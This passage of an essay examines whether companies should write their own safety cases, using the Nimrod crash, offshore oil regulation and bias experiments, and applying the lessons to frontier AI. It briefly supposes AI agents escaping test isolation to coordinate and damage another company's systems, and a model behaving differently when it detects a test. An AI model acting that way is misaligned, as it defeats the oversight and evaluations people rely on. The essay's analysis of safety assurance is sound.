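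The staff at Kinloss would have been less likely to see the danger than Haddon-Cave's criticism might suggest. He mentions that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody because people had come to regard them as normal. He thinks a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". Everyone involved in the safety case assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and the crews could easily have assumed the same. Still, a case that correctly described a hot duct and fortnightly leaks would have made the fire risk much harder for a competent engineer to overlook.

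BAE Systems knew that its analysis was incomplete. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fatal one was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many of these hazards remained at the handover meetings in 2004. The Ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

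That team's role complicates the usual lesson. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that the Ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case, but his own review attributes the last phase of the work to the Ministry. The team belonged to the same ministry as the aircrew and still failed to involve them. An operator's head office can know as little about the daily work as a contractor does. The Nimrod example supports having the operator write the safety case only if people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write it.

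Haddon-Cave's recommendations reflect this. He wanted the armed services or the regulator to draw up the cases instead of outsourcing them to industry, and he wanted front-line maintainers and operators to have "a major role" in writing and maintaining them. He quoted the head of Air Command, who said that air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft are "operated and flown". According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the Ministry accepted 62 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. The Authority's rules do not follow his proposal that the regulator own each case.

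However, an operator who is close to the work can still describe it inaccurately. Pennington, who chaired the public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of the butcher responsible. The plan contained false statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. Few operators are closer to their work than a butcher. If he wrote the plan himself, he either did not understand the hazards or chose not to describe them.

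### What AI developers know

A developer that hosts its own frontier model is also the operator, so the gap between the two roles ought to be smaller than it was between BAE Systems and the crews at Kinloss. The same company trains the model, sets its safeguards, runs it for customers and may use it internally before anyone outside has seen it. It knows things that outsiders cannot look up and might not learn from months of questioning the public version, such as what data it used, what it changed between versions and how much its staff let the model do unsupervised.

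Knowing how a model was designed is less useful for predicting its behaviour than knowing how an aircraft was designed. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. The developer has all those numbers but still cannot fully explain what the model has learned. BAE Systems could have settled the question of the fire suppression system by sending someone to look in the bay, but an AI company cannot inspect its model to find out whether it will carry out a task in a way nobody intended. It has to test and monitor the model, and an outside team with the same access could do much of that too. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched already relies partly on outside experts and external red-teamers.

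A developer could also be wrong about a model in use. Suppose a company tests several hundred AI agents at once in a setting designed to keep them apart, and the agents find a way to exchange messages. A safety case written from the test plan would describe the agents as isolated. Like the Nimrod safety case on the cross-feed duct, it would misdescribe the system in operation, and nobody could correct it without looking at what the agents were doing.

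If the agents in this example went on to interfere with another company's computers, the victim might well notice before the developer did, because it could see the damage to its own systems. The developer would hold the records of where the interference came from and how the agents had coordinated it, so an outside investigator would probably need evidence from both companies. The developer would be better placed than anyone else to find the cause, but its staff would have to read the records to know what the agents had done.

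### What to write and what to disclose

If an outside author could write an accurate account using every relevant document the company had, the company's knowledge would be a reason for it to disclose what it knows, but not a reason for it to write the safety case itself.

A company can share most of its knowledge of the design with an outsider, who can work from drawings, test results and training records, and inspect the system to check them. The duty to disclose has to be broad, though, because the most important thing BAE Systems knew about the Nimrod safety case was how much of it remained unfinished. A company should disclose unresolved hazards and failed tests along with its finished results. For an AI developer, that would include what its staff do not understand about the model's behaviour.

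Documents often don't show how a system is really used, because they are out of date or describe what managers think is happening. A good consultant would have spent a week at Kinloss and asked the crews about the duct, and an outsider could probably write an accurate account of a system on a given date. But the work keeps changing. Nimrods flew more intensively from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while growing older and harder to maintain. Someone has to notice such changes as they occur and correct the safety case, and the operator's staff are the only people who are there every day.

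The operator should write the account of how it runs the system, drawing much of it from the people who do the work. An AI developer should write the equivalent account of what its agents can access, who monitors them and what happens after an alarm. It should base this on logs and on interviews with its engineers, since a description copied from company policy could repeat the policy's mistakes.

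Knowledge of hazards is the weakest argument for letting the company write the safety case alone. Occidental's consultants and its own engineers had recognised the danger of a gas fire, but the managers dismissed it. A competent outsider who had seen Occidental's answer to the 1986 consultants might have asked whether the shutdown valves and deluge system would survive the first explosion. A company should have to disclose every serious warning it has received and explain why it accepted or rejected each one. If it must still do the hazard analysis itself, the reason has to be what it learns by doing so.

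## What a company learns by writing the case itself

In Wilkinson's view, the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, and from the changes to equipment and management that this work prompts. He writes that the duty to produce a case should make an operator know its own installation "even better". An outsider with every drawing and a week on the platform might write an accurate case and leave the operator's engineers knowing no more about their hazards than before. Wilkinson would think most of that effort wasted. A company also learns very little by handing its documents to somebody else, so disclosure is no substitute for writing the case itself.

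### From a hazard to a procedure

Suppose engineers are preparing the case for a gas platform. They list the ways gas could escape and, beside each, the equipment and procedures that should prevent the escape or limit the harm. For each control, they then set a performance standard, which defines what the control has to do. Thompson and Taylor, of the consultancy ERM, want a standard to cover the control's function, availability, reliability, ability to survive an accident and connections with other systems.

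Engineers writing the case for a shutdown valve would have to state how fast it must close, find test records showing that it does, and work out whether a nearby explosion would damage it or cut its power. If Occidental's managers had been required to answer the question about explosions in writing, they would have found the weakness in their valves or at least left a record of why they dismissed it.

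If the engineers cannot name a control, or cannot find evidence that it works, they have found a gap. They can then change the design, add equipment or rewrite a procedure before the regulator reads anything. The regulator still influences this work. Some managers told researchers working for HSE that the prospect of its scrutiny had started a constructive debate inside their companies, and one said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

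The last step comes after the regulator has accepted the case. Wilkinson argues that staff are more likely to do the right thing if they know why it is right than if they are only following a rule. For example, a fitter who knows that the permit is the night shift's only warning of an open pipe has a good reason to fill it in properly. Wilkinson also thinks that accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards in their own safety cases. If so, this step could prevent more accidents than the search for gaps, but only if what the company learns reaches the people who do the work.

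### Two platforms

Wilkinson gives two offshore examples. One operator anticipated the safety case regulations and reconsidered where its crew should live. It built a separate supporting structure, put new accommodation on it and connected it to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge. It based the bridge's length on a prediction of what would happen if a riser (a pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform) failed on the main complex.

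The other operator had modified a 1970s oil platform to receive an extra pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, it realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so any failure there would have had major consequences. It spent about £6 million correcting this.

The pipework is better evidence that the operator learned something. After Piper Alpha, any operator might have thought of moving its living quarters away from the gas, and the analysis may have done little more than set the distance. The missing valves were particular to one platform, and the operator seems not to have noticed they were missing until it had to examine the whole installation. A modification that made sense when engineers added it had created a hazard, as with the hot duct on the Nimrod.

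Wilkinson chose these examples to illustrate the benefits of safety cases. He does not say how many operators prepared one and found nothing, or whether the operators' own staff or hired consultants did the analysis. He also mentions some early evidence from onshore chemical sites, where operators preparing safety reports found that they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances. They found this before HSE had examined the reports, so the regulator had not pointed it out.

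### The 1995 evaluation

HSE's evaluation of the offshore regulations combines five studies. Researchers at Aberdeen University conducted three of them, choosing the companies themselves and concealing the companies' identities from HSE to encourage frank answers.

| Study | Who ran it | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Aberdeen University | Interviews with 78 people in 25 companies | Wide support for safety cases; 9 of 21 duty holders reported a direct influence on their safety management systems |
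| Costs | Aberdeen University | Figures from 19 duty holders | £134.5 million on preparing cases and £779.6 million on remedial work, 1992 to 1995 |
| Workforce | Aberdeen University | 1,102 questionnaires from workers travelling offshore | Over 80 per cent thought that managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988 |
| Assessment of cases | HSE | Its own records to the end of March 1995 | In a limited sample, about 10 per cent of formal queries led to tangible improvements |
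| Risk | HSE | Estimates from 13 safety cases, before and after remedial work | Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19 |

The managers said quantified risk assessment had revealed risks they had not known about, and had helped them rank the known ones and plan maintenance. Most thought changes in attitudes, procedures and management mattered more than new equipment. Fifteen of the 16 oil and gas companies said the regulations had also benefited their operations overseas, and three large ones had applied a safety case approach worldwide. British law did not require them to use it abroad, so their doing so is better evidence of learning than anything the companies did to win acceptance in Britain. Some of the largest also saw the approach as a competitive advantage.

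However, managers were judging their own work less than two years after the regulations came into force. Three smaller companies could not take part because their managers were too busy, and small companies may have found it hardest to prepare their cases. The Aberdeen researchers acknowledged that a full evaluation would require studying documents and working practices as well as interviewing managers.

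The 19 companies spent nearly six times as much on remedial work as on preparing safety cases, so the exercise led to more than paperwork. But the largest named item was £201.7 million for temporary refuges, which Cullen's report had already called for. No company needed to study its hazards to discover that requirement. The studies could only help it decide where the refuge should go and what it had to withstand. Companies spent another £120.5 million on moving or separating living quarters and £69.7 million on gas detection.

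Only six oil companies included the time of managers and senior executives in their figures, and the researchers estimated that the others left out roughly £100 million. This is unfortunate, because the hours managers spent thinking about hazards are the nearest thing to a measure of the effort they should have learned from.

It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the safety case regulations. Twelve duty holders said the regulations had no direct influence on their safety management systems, and 10 of them named the Cullen report as the main influence. Others mentioned the shock of Piper Alpha or new ideas about business management, and one called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". HSE points out that some companies probably acted early because they expected the regulations, which makes the causes harder to separate. Companies can also make expensive improvements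 without writing a safety case. Between 1988 and 1992 the same 19 companies committed £465 million to emergency shutdown valves, which a separate set of regulations had required since 1989.

The fall in expected deaths has similar problems. Operators' staff and contractors calculated the risks before and after, and the lower total assumes that the companies would finish all the work they had planned. HSE also says that some of that work had commercial reasons. But 82 per cent of the reduction came from three old platforms, one started up in 1970 and two in 1978. If the estimates are even roughly right, their operators had left large, reducible risks in place despite 15 years or more of experience running the platforms. Even the operator of the newest platform in the sample, which began production in 1993, found ways to cut the estimated risk to each worker by 60 per cent.

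HSE's assessment records could support the idea that companies fixed most problems before HSE assessed their cases. In the sample, 45 per cent of HSE's queries led companies to clarify their argument, another 45 per cent to supply more information, and only about 10 per cent to make a tangible improvement. HSE suggests that the expectation of scrutiny may have had at least as much effect as the scrutiny itself. But the figures are weak evidence on their own, because they would also fit a regulator that asked too many questions about paperwork.

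All of the companies had to prepare safety cases, and HSE did not compare cases written by staff with those written by consultants. Its evaluation is therefore stronger evidence that preparing a case leads to improvements than that the company must write the case itself.

### What companies learned from consultants

Most duty holders had contracted out their quantified risk assessment, so many of the managers who praised it were presumably praising contractors' work. A company can evidently learn about its hazards from an analysis it has bought. But HSE reports that many companies were moving away from contractors by 1995. In-house specialists were more likely to understand how the assessment fitted into the company's organisation and operations, and they remained available after delivering their report. These companies had already used contractors, so their change of mind is some evidence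 for doing the work in-house.

Some managers had also found it hard to accept an assessment that contradicted their own judgement and experience. This could be stubbornness, like Occidental's when it dismissed its consultants' warning about a gas fire, but the manager may also be right. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran beside the accommodation block. A quantified assessment found that the risks did not justify any changes, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise. The platform eventually got stronger blast walls, stronger pipeline supports and an automatic pressure-release system. A company that cannot follow the calculation will struggle to tell when to trust or overrule its consultants.

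Evidence from the railways is less favourable to consultants. Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash endorsed the use of safety cases, but witnesses told him that cases written by outside consultants had been ineffective. Executives admitted to the same inquiry that their employees' input had surprised them, and a consultant who worked only with head office would have missed that input too. However, this evidence is testimony, not a measurement, and a railway company that handed over its whole safety case may have cared less about safety in the first place and might have produced a poor one by itself.

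A company's safety department can learn a great deal from writing the safety case while its offshore workers learn almost nothing. The Aberdeen survey found that few offshore workers had taken an active part in their installation's safety case. Of those who had, about half commented on the case and half helped to prepare it. Nineteen per cent of safety representatives, who speak for the workforce, did not seem to know that managers had a legal duty to consult them. The technical difficulty of the risk assessments kept many workers from taking part, and companies struggled to make a complicated document useful to a particular worksite.

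### Cases of 800 pages

By 2018, Thompson and Taylor doubted whether offshore safety cases still did what Cullen had intended. A case could run to 800 or 1,000 pages, and most of the workforce never read it. They asked whether producing and maintaining these documents reduced risk, or mainly kept "consultants and others busy in well-paid jobs". They wrote that companies had once used the safety case to challenge an installation's design and operation, but now appeared to treat it as a box-ticking exercise for the regulator.

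They blame several requirements for the length of a safety case. The number of regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and the number of schedules, which tend to specify what a case must contain, grew from 8 to 14. A case has to be self-contained, so the company copies in information it already keeps in searchable databases. Each of the regulator's specialists wants enough detail to assess their subject. The case must also cover room temperatures, windows and lavatories, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

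Wilkinson says HSE's inspectors at first pressed for great detail because vague statements are hard to judge and even harder to enforce. Early offshore cases therefore served the regulator better than the operator's own staff. Some older nuclear sites had cases made up of thousands of documents.

The sections on management may be the most worrying example. Thompson and Taylor say these can exceed 100 pages, and want companies to describe the system the workforce really uses instead of one that suits the regulator's assessment templates. An engineer who describes an idealised system learns what the templates require, and could even come to believe that the platform works that way.

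Their paper is an argument from professional experience, without data. They do not show that platforms with long safety cases have more accidents, and they do not give a figure for how many cases consultants write. As consultants, they have seen the practice they criticise first-hand, but consultants could also get work from the redesign they recommend, which includes replacing the traditional document with interactive software.

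Thompson and Taylor still accept that writing a safety case while designing an installation, and updating it later, both reduce the risk of major accidents. They want a shorter case that concentrates on major hazards, the controls for them and the evidence that those controls work, with links to everything else. The company is most likely to learn something from the parts they would keep. They also suggest a "light" version that the workforce could read.

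Timing raises a similar problem. By March 1995, HSE had received 13 safety cases for installations still at the design stage, and some had arrived too late for its comments to affect the project much. Detail emerges as a design develops, so a company that waits until it can submit a detailed case will almost inevitably submit it late. The engineers can learn most from a rough analysis done while moving a wall still means changing a drawing. The polished text can follow months later, and it matters much less who writes it.

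### Analysis and text

The operator in Wilkinson's second example benefited when somebody realised that the valves were missing. The danger did not depend on who later wrote the paragraph about the pipework. This suggests that the company's staff need to help find hazards, choose controls and decide what to change, but need not write the final text.

Writing a safety case can be part of the analysis. It is easy to say in a meeting that a valve will close after an explosion, but an engineer who has to write down why may discover that nobody has checked the power supply. If a consultant writes the explanation instead, the consultant discovers the gap and has to choose between raising it with the platform's staff and wording the claim more vaguely. The company's engineers should therefore write down their reasons for relying on each important control, even if only in rough notes. A consultant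 can then put the notes in order, add cross-references and draft the summary, as long as the engineers check that the finished text still states their reasons correctly.

Requiring staff to write every page would probably teach them less. A maintenance supervisor who knows why a pump keeps failing has limited time for the safety case, and would use it better writing about that pump than describing the washrooms. Companies short of staff might also give the whole document to a few full-time writers in the safety department, who would meet the rule without involving the people who run the platform.

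A regulator could test what a company has learned by questioning its staff. An inspector could ask a shift supervisor to explain, without consulting the safety case, what would stop a leak from a particular pipe, why the company chose that control and what the crew should do if it failed. It hardly matters that a consultancy wrote the summary if the supervisor can answer. But if nobody on the platform can, the company has not learned enough from its safety case, even if its own employees wrote all of it.

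The engineers who did the analysis eventually leave, and their replacements inherit the document without the experience of preparing it. Revisions give the new staff a chance to work through the reasoning themselves. In 1995 the Aberdeen researchers expected companies to use more of their own experts for the first round of three-yearly resubmissions. A company that pays a consultant to update the old text may keep its case accurate while fewer of its staff understand it.

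## Whether an author with money at stake can be neutral

A company that analyses its own hazards has a financial stake in the result. An operator cannot sell oil from a new platform until the authority accepts its safety case, and an AI developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a release while its rivals sell theirs. An accident would also cost the company money, perhaps far more than a delay. But the cost of a delay is certain and appears in this year's accounts, while an accident may never happen, or may happen after the managers responsible have left. The company therefore usually has a financial incentive to conclude that the system is safe.

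### Concealment, selective search and misjudgement

Money can distort a safety case in three ways:

- **Deliberate concealment:** the author knows something that counts against the system and leaves it out. BAE Systems did this when it kept from its customer how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.
- **Selective search:** the author looks harder for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence. For example, a team might check every failed test for a mistake in the set-up but accept every pass at once. Everything in its report could be true, and the team might not notice what it was doing.
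- **Sincere misjudgement:** the author has the evidence and honestly gives it the wrong weight. Occidental's managers had received warnings about a gas fire and trusted their shutdown valves anyway.

The objection to company authorship runs these together. It has five premises, and they need different things to be true:

1. The company gains if the reader accepts its safety case. This is a fact about money and needs none of the three distortions.
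2. The prospect of gain distorts what the company writes. Any one of the three would be enough.
3. Employing honest people does not prevent this. Here the objection needs selective search or misjudgement, because honest people do not conceal.
4. The reader cannot correct the distortion. This is most plausible for concealment and selective search, which keep evidence out of the reader's sight. If the author has only misjudged the evidence, a competent reader with the same file can judge it again.
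5. Somebody else would write a less distorted case. This needs at least one of the distortions to come from the company's money, and not from the job of arguing for safety.

Critics often leave the last premise unstated. It deserves more attention, because the best-known critics of safety cases mostly blame the job.

### Being asked to argue that a system is safe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks that asking anyone for such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds. In her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she explains that people interpret evidence in a way that confirms their goal. Those who set out to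 prove that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is safe and build their argument from that. Some such evidence always exists, even for a dangerous system, so a regulator learns very little from the argument. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

Leveson's argument does not depend on the author being dishonest or having money at stake. A consultant or a civil servant given the same instructions would make the same mistakes. Her argument is therefore a better reason to change the question the author is asked than to choose a different author.

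Leveson's own method of hazard analysis does change the question. Engineers write down the constraints that must hold for the system to be safe, then search for scenarios that would break them. According to the slides, a team used the method on a new American missile defence system to look for ways it could launch a missile by accident. The team found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months, and in many of them every component was working as intended. However, Leveson is reporting the success of her own invention, and the team was also "non-advocate", meaning that its members were not there to promote the project. It is hard to know how much of the result to credit to the question, the method or the team's independence.

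Leveson also cites the Nimrod accident, but she overstates her evidence. Her slides claim that the investigation put primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as only one of seven factors, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Like Leveson, he objected that military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why its hazards might make it unsafe. He also found that they tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to keep attention on risk.

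Money matters more directly in the "apologetic safety case", the first of seven traps that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, lists in his article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave summarises. In this trap, the developer discovers an uncomfortable truth about a system already in production. Redesign would be economically or politically unacceptable, so the author writes something like "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

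Readers can't identify a biased argument by its form, because many sound engineering arguments have the same form. For example, a platform with a slow-closing valve may still be safe if the fire wall holds for long enough. But the author might have rejected that argument before the company paid for the valve. This is another reason to do a rough analysis early in the design.

Another of Kelly's traps is the "approximation to the truth". A diagram states that the company has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log, but the log doesn't fully support that claim. An author could do this sincerely or in the hope that nobody checks the log.

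Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the same worry about AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argues that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" because it puts them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they see. If he is right, the harm could extend to later models, because the people who write one model's safety case may also be the people the company relies on to notice problems with the next.

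Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a safety case done badly. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion without scrutiny, whereas a good case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes how safety cases are meant to work, but it does not show that researchers would write good ones with a launch date approaching. Joshua Clymer, who has written about safety cases for AI, reports the opposite effect on himself. Thinking about them drew his attention to faults too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model. Greenblatt and Clymer could both be right, because working out what a safety argument would require may improve a researcher's thinking even if having to finish one by a deadline makes it worse.

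There is little direct evidence on how common the bias is. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have demonstrated that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Peter Ladkin disagrees. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, he says he sees no systematic bias in the dozen or fewer professional assessors he has worked with, most of whom work under safety case regimes. He also knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, which do not use safety cases, and to regulators that do. He mentions finding only one study that seemed to address the issue.

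Ladkin's colleagues assess systems for a living, so his experience is better evidence about reviewers than about authors. An organisation can also be biased even if none of its engineers seems to be. *Probative Blindness* describes safety activities that increase people's confidence more than their knowledge of real problems. Skilled, well-meaning engineers can do this work enthusiastically while their organisation's beliefs about safety drift further from the truth.

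### Two readings of one legal file

Better evidence about honest people comes from experiments on lawsuits. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, 1995) reports an experiment in which 94 pairs of students were given a dispute based on a real case in Texas. A motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from the driver of a car that had collided with him. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps.

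Each student privately predicted how much a real judge, who had read the same file, had awarded the motorcyclist. A prediction within $5,000 of the award earned a small cash bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, and their legal costs rose as they talked. If they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

The experimenters varied only when the students learned their roles. Half of the pairs learned them before reading the file, and the other half after.

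| When the students learned their roles | Average gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | $18,555 | 28 per cent |
| After reading the file | $6,936 | 6 per cent |

The students playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than their opponents did. They had no reason to bluff, because their opponents never saw the predictions and an inaccurate one could only lose them the bonus. Both sides had the same 27 pages, so neither could hide evidence or look for more. The students seem to have read the file differently once they knew what they wanted it to show. This is good evidence that hiring honest people is not enough.

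The stakes were also tiny. The students received one real dollar for every $10,000 they won in the case, and they had held their roles for only minutes. An engineer who has spent three years on a platform is presumably more attached to it than the students were to their roles. But if a role and a few dollars can bias people this much, a consultant whose brief is to argue for safety could be biased too, even on a fixed fee. The experiments therefore weaken the premise that somebody else would write a less distorted case, unless that person has a different brief.

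In a later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe two attempts to remove the bias. Telling students about the bias beforehand made no difference. When students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own side's case, the gap between predictions was about $4,700, compared with about $21,800 for students who had not made a list, and failures to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

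A safety case differs from a lawsuit in ways that matter here. The right compensation for an injury is largely a matter of opinion, but how fast a valve closes is not, so I would expect less bias about the valve than about whether a particular explosion is credible or whether a test resembles real use. The experimenters also measured how far apart the two sides were, not how far each was from the truth. The company's engineers always know which side they are on before they read anything, so nobody can wait until afterwards to tell them.

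Authors with money at stake can still list the weaknesses in their safety case. A regulator could require every safety case to include its authors' strongest reasons for thinking the system might be unsafe. The list would cost almost nothing, and the experiments suggest it would help more than a training course on bias.

### How a sceptical reader makes silence expensive

Even if every company-written safety case is biased, it might still be useful, because a reader who knows about the bias can allow for it. Wilkinson makes this argument in reply to Leveson about offshore oil and gas. He agrees with her about confirmation bias and says it is why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. On this view, the author doesn't need to be neutral if the reader is sceptical and competent.

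In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can rely on information from a party with a stake in the decision. In their model, the interested party knows the facts and the decision-maker does not. The interested party can omit facts or be vague, but it cannot lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever it says.

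Take a shutdown valve that closes in 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds, with each time equally likely. The operator has tested the valve and knows the answer. It can show the regulator the test certificate or say nothing, and it wants the regulator to think that the valve is fast. What happens depends on how the regulator interprets silence:

| The regulator treats a missing certificate as | Operators who do better by showing it | Operators who stay silent |
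|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds, the average of all four times | 10 and 20 | 30 and 40 |
| 35 seconds, the average of 30 and 40 | 10, 20 and 30 | 40 |
| 40 seconds, the worst time | 10, 20 and 30 | 40 (or it shows the certificate, which makes no difference) |

A trusting regulator starts in the first row and gives slow valves the benefit of the doubt. Once it notices that operators with fast valves always show their certificates, it should realise that those who show none have slow valves, and move to the second row. The 30-second valve now looks slower than it is, so its operator shows its certificate too, and only the operator with the slowest valve still shows none. A sceptical regulator starts in the last row and learns the truth about every valve, although every operator was trying to make its own look good.

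Vagueness doesn't help the operator either. If it says only that the valve closes "within 30 seconds", the regulator assumes 30. Similarly, if it reports passing two of three required tests, the regulator treats it as having failed the third.

A sceptical regulator treats a missing result as the worst possible one, so an operator gains nothing by hiding a result. This also discourages some selective testing, because the regulator will count a skipped test as failed. Scepticism helps less with sincere misjudgement. The regulator can ignore the author's opinion and judge the facts afresh, but if neither of them has thought of a hazard, neither will notice that evidence about it is missing.

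Real readers may also be less sceptical than the model requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a similar game in a laboratory. Players with bad news often stayed silent and benefited, because the other players guessed too favourably about what they were hiding. The guessers improved when they got feedback after each round. A safety regulator gets very little such feedback, because most platforms with a hidden fault do not have an accident in a given year. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, another mailing list discussion, adds that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors. A regulator who reads 400 pages of argument for safety before asking what is missing gives the author a considerable advantage.

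### Knowing which results could exist

A reader can count an omission against an author only if the reader notices it. *Introduction to Safety Cases*, a set of lecture slides (Kelly, 2011), lists a "knowledge imbalance" among the reasons for having safety cases, meaning that developers know more about their products than regulators do. A sceptical reader can still notice omissions despite some imbalance. The regulator in the example did not know how fast the valve closed, but it knew that the platform had a valve and that valves have closing times, which was enough to notice if the closing time was missing.

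For an oil platform, this condition holds fairly well. Platforms differ, but they share pipes, pumps and fire hazards, and HSE has been reading safety cases for them since the early 1990s. An inspector who has read dozens would notice if one left out whether the refuge would survive a gas fire. Reviewing cases this way takes many inspectors. When Leveson wrote in 2014, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had roughly 100 people auditing 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, and she concluded that safety cases would be impractical there. Wilkinson's reply depends on a good regulator, so it fails in a country that will not pay for one.

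A standard can also lead readers to ask for too little. Ladkin sees no general bias among assessors, but he does see bias where the rules encourage it. One international standard lets companies reuse old software in a new system as "proven in use", and he considers its documentation requirements for this weak. A reader who checks only for the required documents would find nothing missing.

Frontier AI meets the condition much less well. A developer can test many versions of a model, with different prompts and tools, and nobody outside knows how many tests it ran. This matters even if every result it publishes is true. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test one time in ten. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A reader who sees one pass and does not know about the other 19 attempts learns almost nothing about whether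 the model is dangerous.

The developer can also say that it never ran the test. Ronald Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why this excuse is useful. In the valve example, suppose that half of the operators have no test result and the regulator cannot tell which. If the operators with 30-second and 40-second valves stay silent, they are grouped with the untested operators, whose valves take 25 seconds on average. The average for all the silent operators is then about 28 seconds, so an operator with a 30-second valve now does better by hiding its certificate.

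A regulator can make a test compulsory and treat a missing result as a failure, whatever the developer's excuse. An AI developer could also register its tests with an outsider before running them, including the number of attempts, much as drug companies register clinical trials. The outsider could then see which results were missing. But the regulator would still need to know which tests were worth requiring, and for a model with new abilities, the developer may be the first to find out.

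### Checking what the author claims

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the interested party cannot get away with a false statement. This holds for much of what an operator claims about a platform, since an inspector can time a valve, open a cupboard or ask a supervisor to start the fire pumps. An inspector could have disproved several of the false statements in the Nimrod safety case within an afternoon by examining the aircraft.

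Estimates of rare events, such as a riser failing once in 10,000 years, cannot be checked by observation. Leveson describes a European regulator who told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted applicants' calculations of the probability of failure. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. A sceptical reader can do little with such an estimate except demand the reasoning behind it.

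British nuclear regulation offers a partial remedy. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, says the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires "independent confidence building measures", which are checks separate from the supplier that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable. If a claim survives a serious attempt to disprove it, the reader has a reason to believe it besides the author's good faith.

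An outsider with access to the same model, prompts and tools can rerun a test published in an AI safety case, but claims about the likelihood of a catastrophe are much harder to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that third parties can struggle to trust a developer's argument if its probabilities are subjective or rest on reasoning they cannot see. It proposes a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert estimates, with language models playing the experts. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong, for example because the models might share a blind spot.

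Unlike a valve, an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test. If it does, an accurate report of the test would misrepresent how the model behaves in use. A reader could verify every result and still be misled, even if the developer was honest. Rerunning the test might not help, because the model might recognise the second test too. The reader would need evidence from real use, and the developer holds most of that.

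### Being able to refuse

The operator with the 30-second valve produced its certificate because the regulator's opinion mattered to it. British offshore law gives that opinion a lot of weight, so the companies that fitted new equipment after HSE questioned their cases had a strong reason to respond. It is harder for a regulator to refuse a safety case when the platform is already producing oil, because refusal puts people out of work and stops tax revenue. But if the regulator never refuses, the threat will eventually stop working. HSE is better placed to refuse than the old Department of Energy, which had to look after oil production as well as safety.

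In Buhl and colleagues' process for AI, the senior managers who make the decision can also refuse a safety case, but they have the same money at stake as the author, so their scepticism is worth less. Greenblatt has a related worry about the tests used in a safety case. Some would count towards safety if the model passed but might not change anyone's plans if it failed, so they could only help the developer's argument.

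Customers can refuse as well, by choosing another model. This gives a developer some reason to disclose faults that would harm customers, such as bad code or leaked data. It gives the developer much less reason to disclose risks to strangers, such as a model that helps somebody plan an attack, because the customer may never be harmed. Public criticism might embarrass a developer into publishing a missing result, and a law requiring publication would be stronger. But if the developer can release the model whatever outsiders conclude, it can often leave the result unpublished even when they assume the worst.

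## Developer-written AI safety cases checked by outsiders

Most proposals for frontier AI have the developer write the safety case and someone else check it. In the usual version, which Buhl and colleagues set out in 2024, the developer prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer then tests the argument, and a board of directors or a regulator decides what to do.

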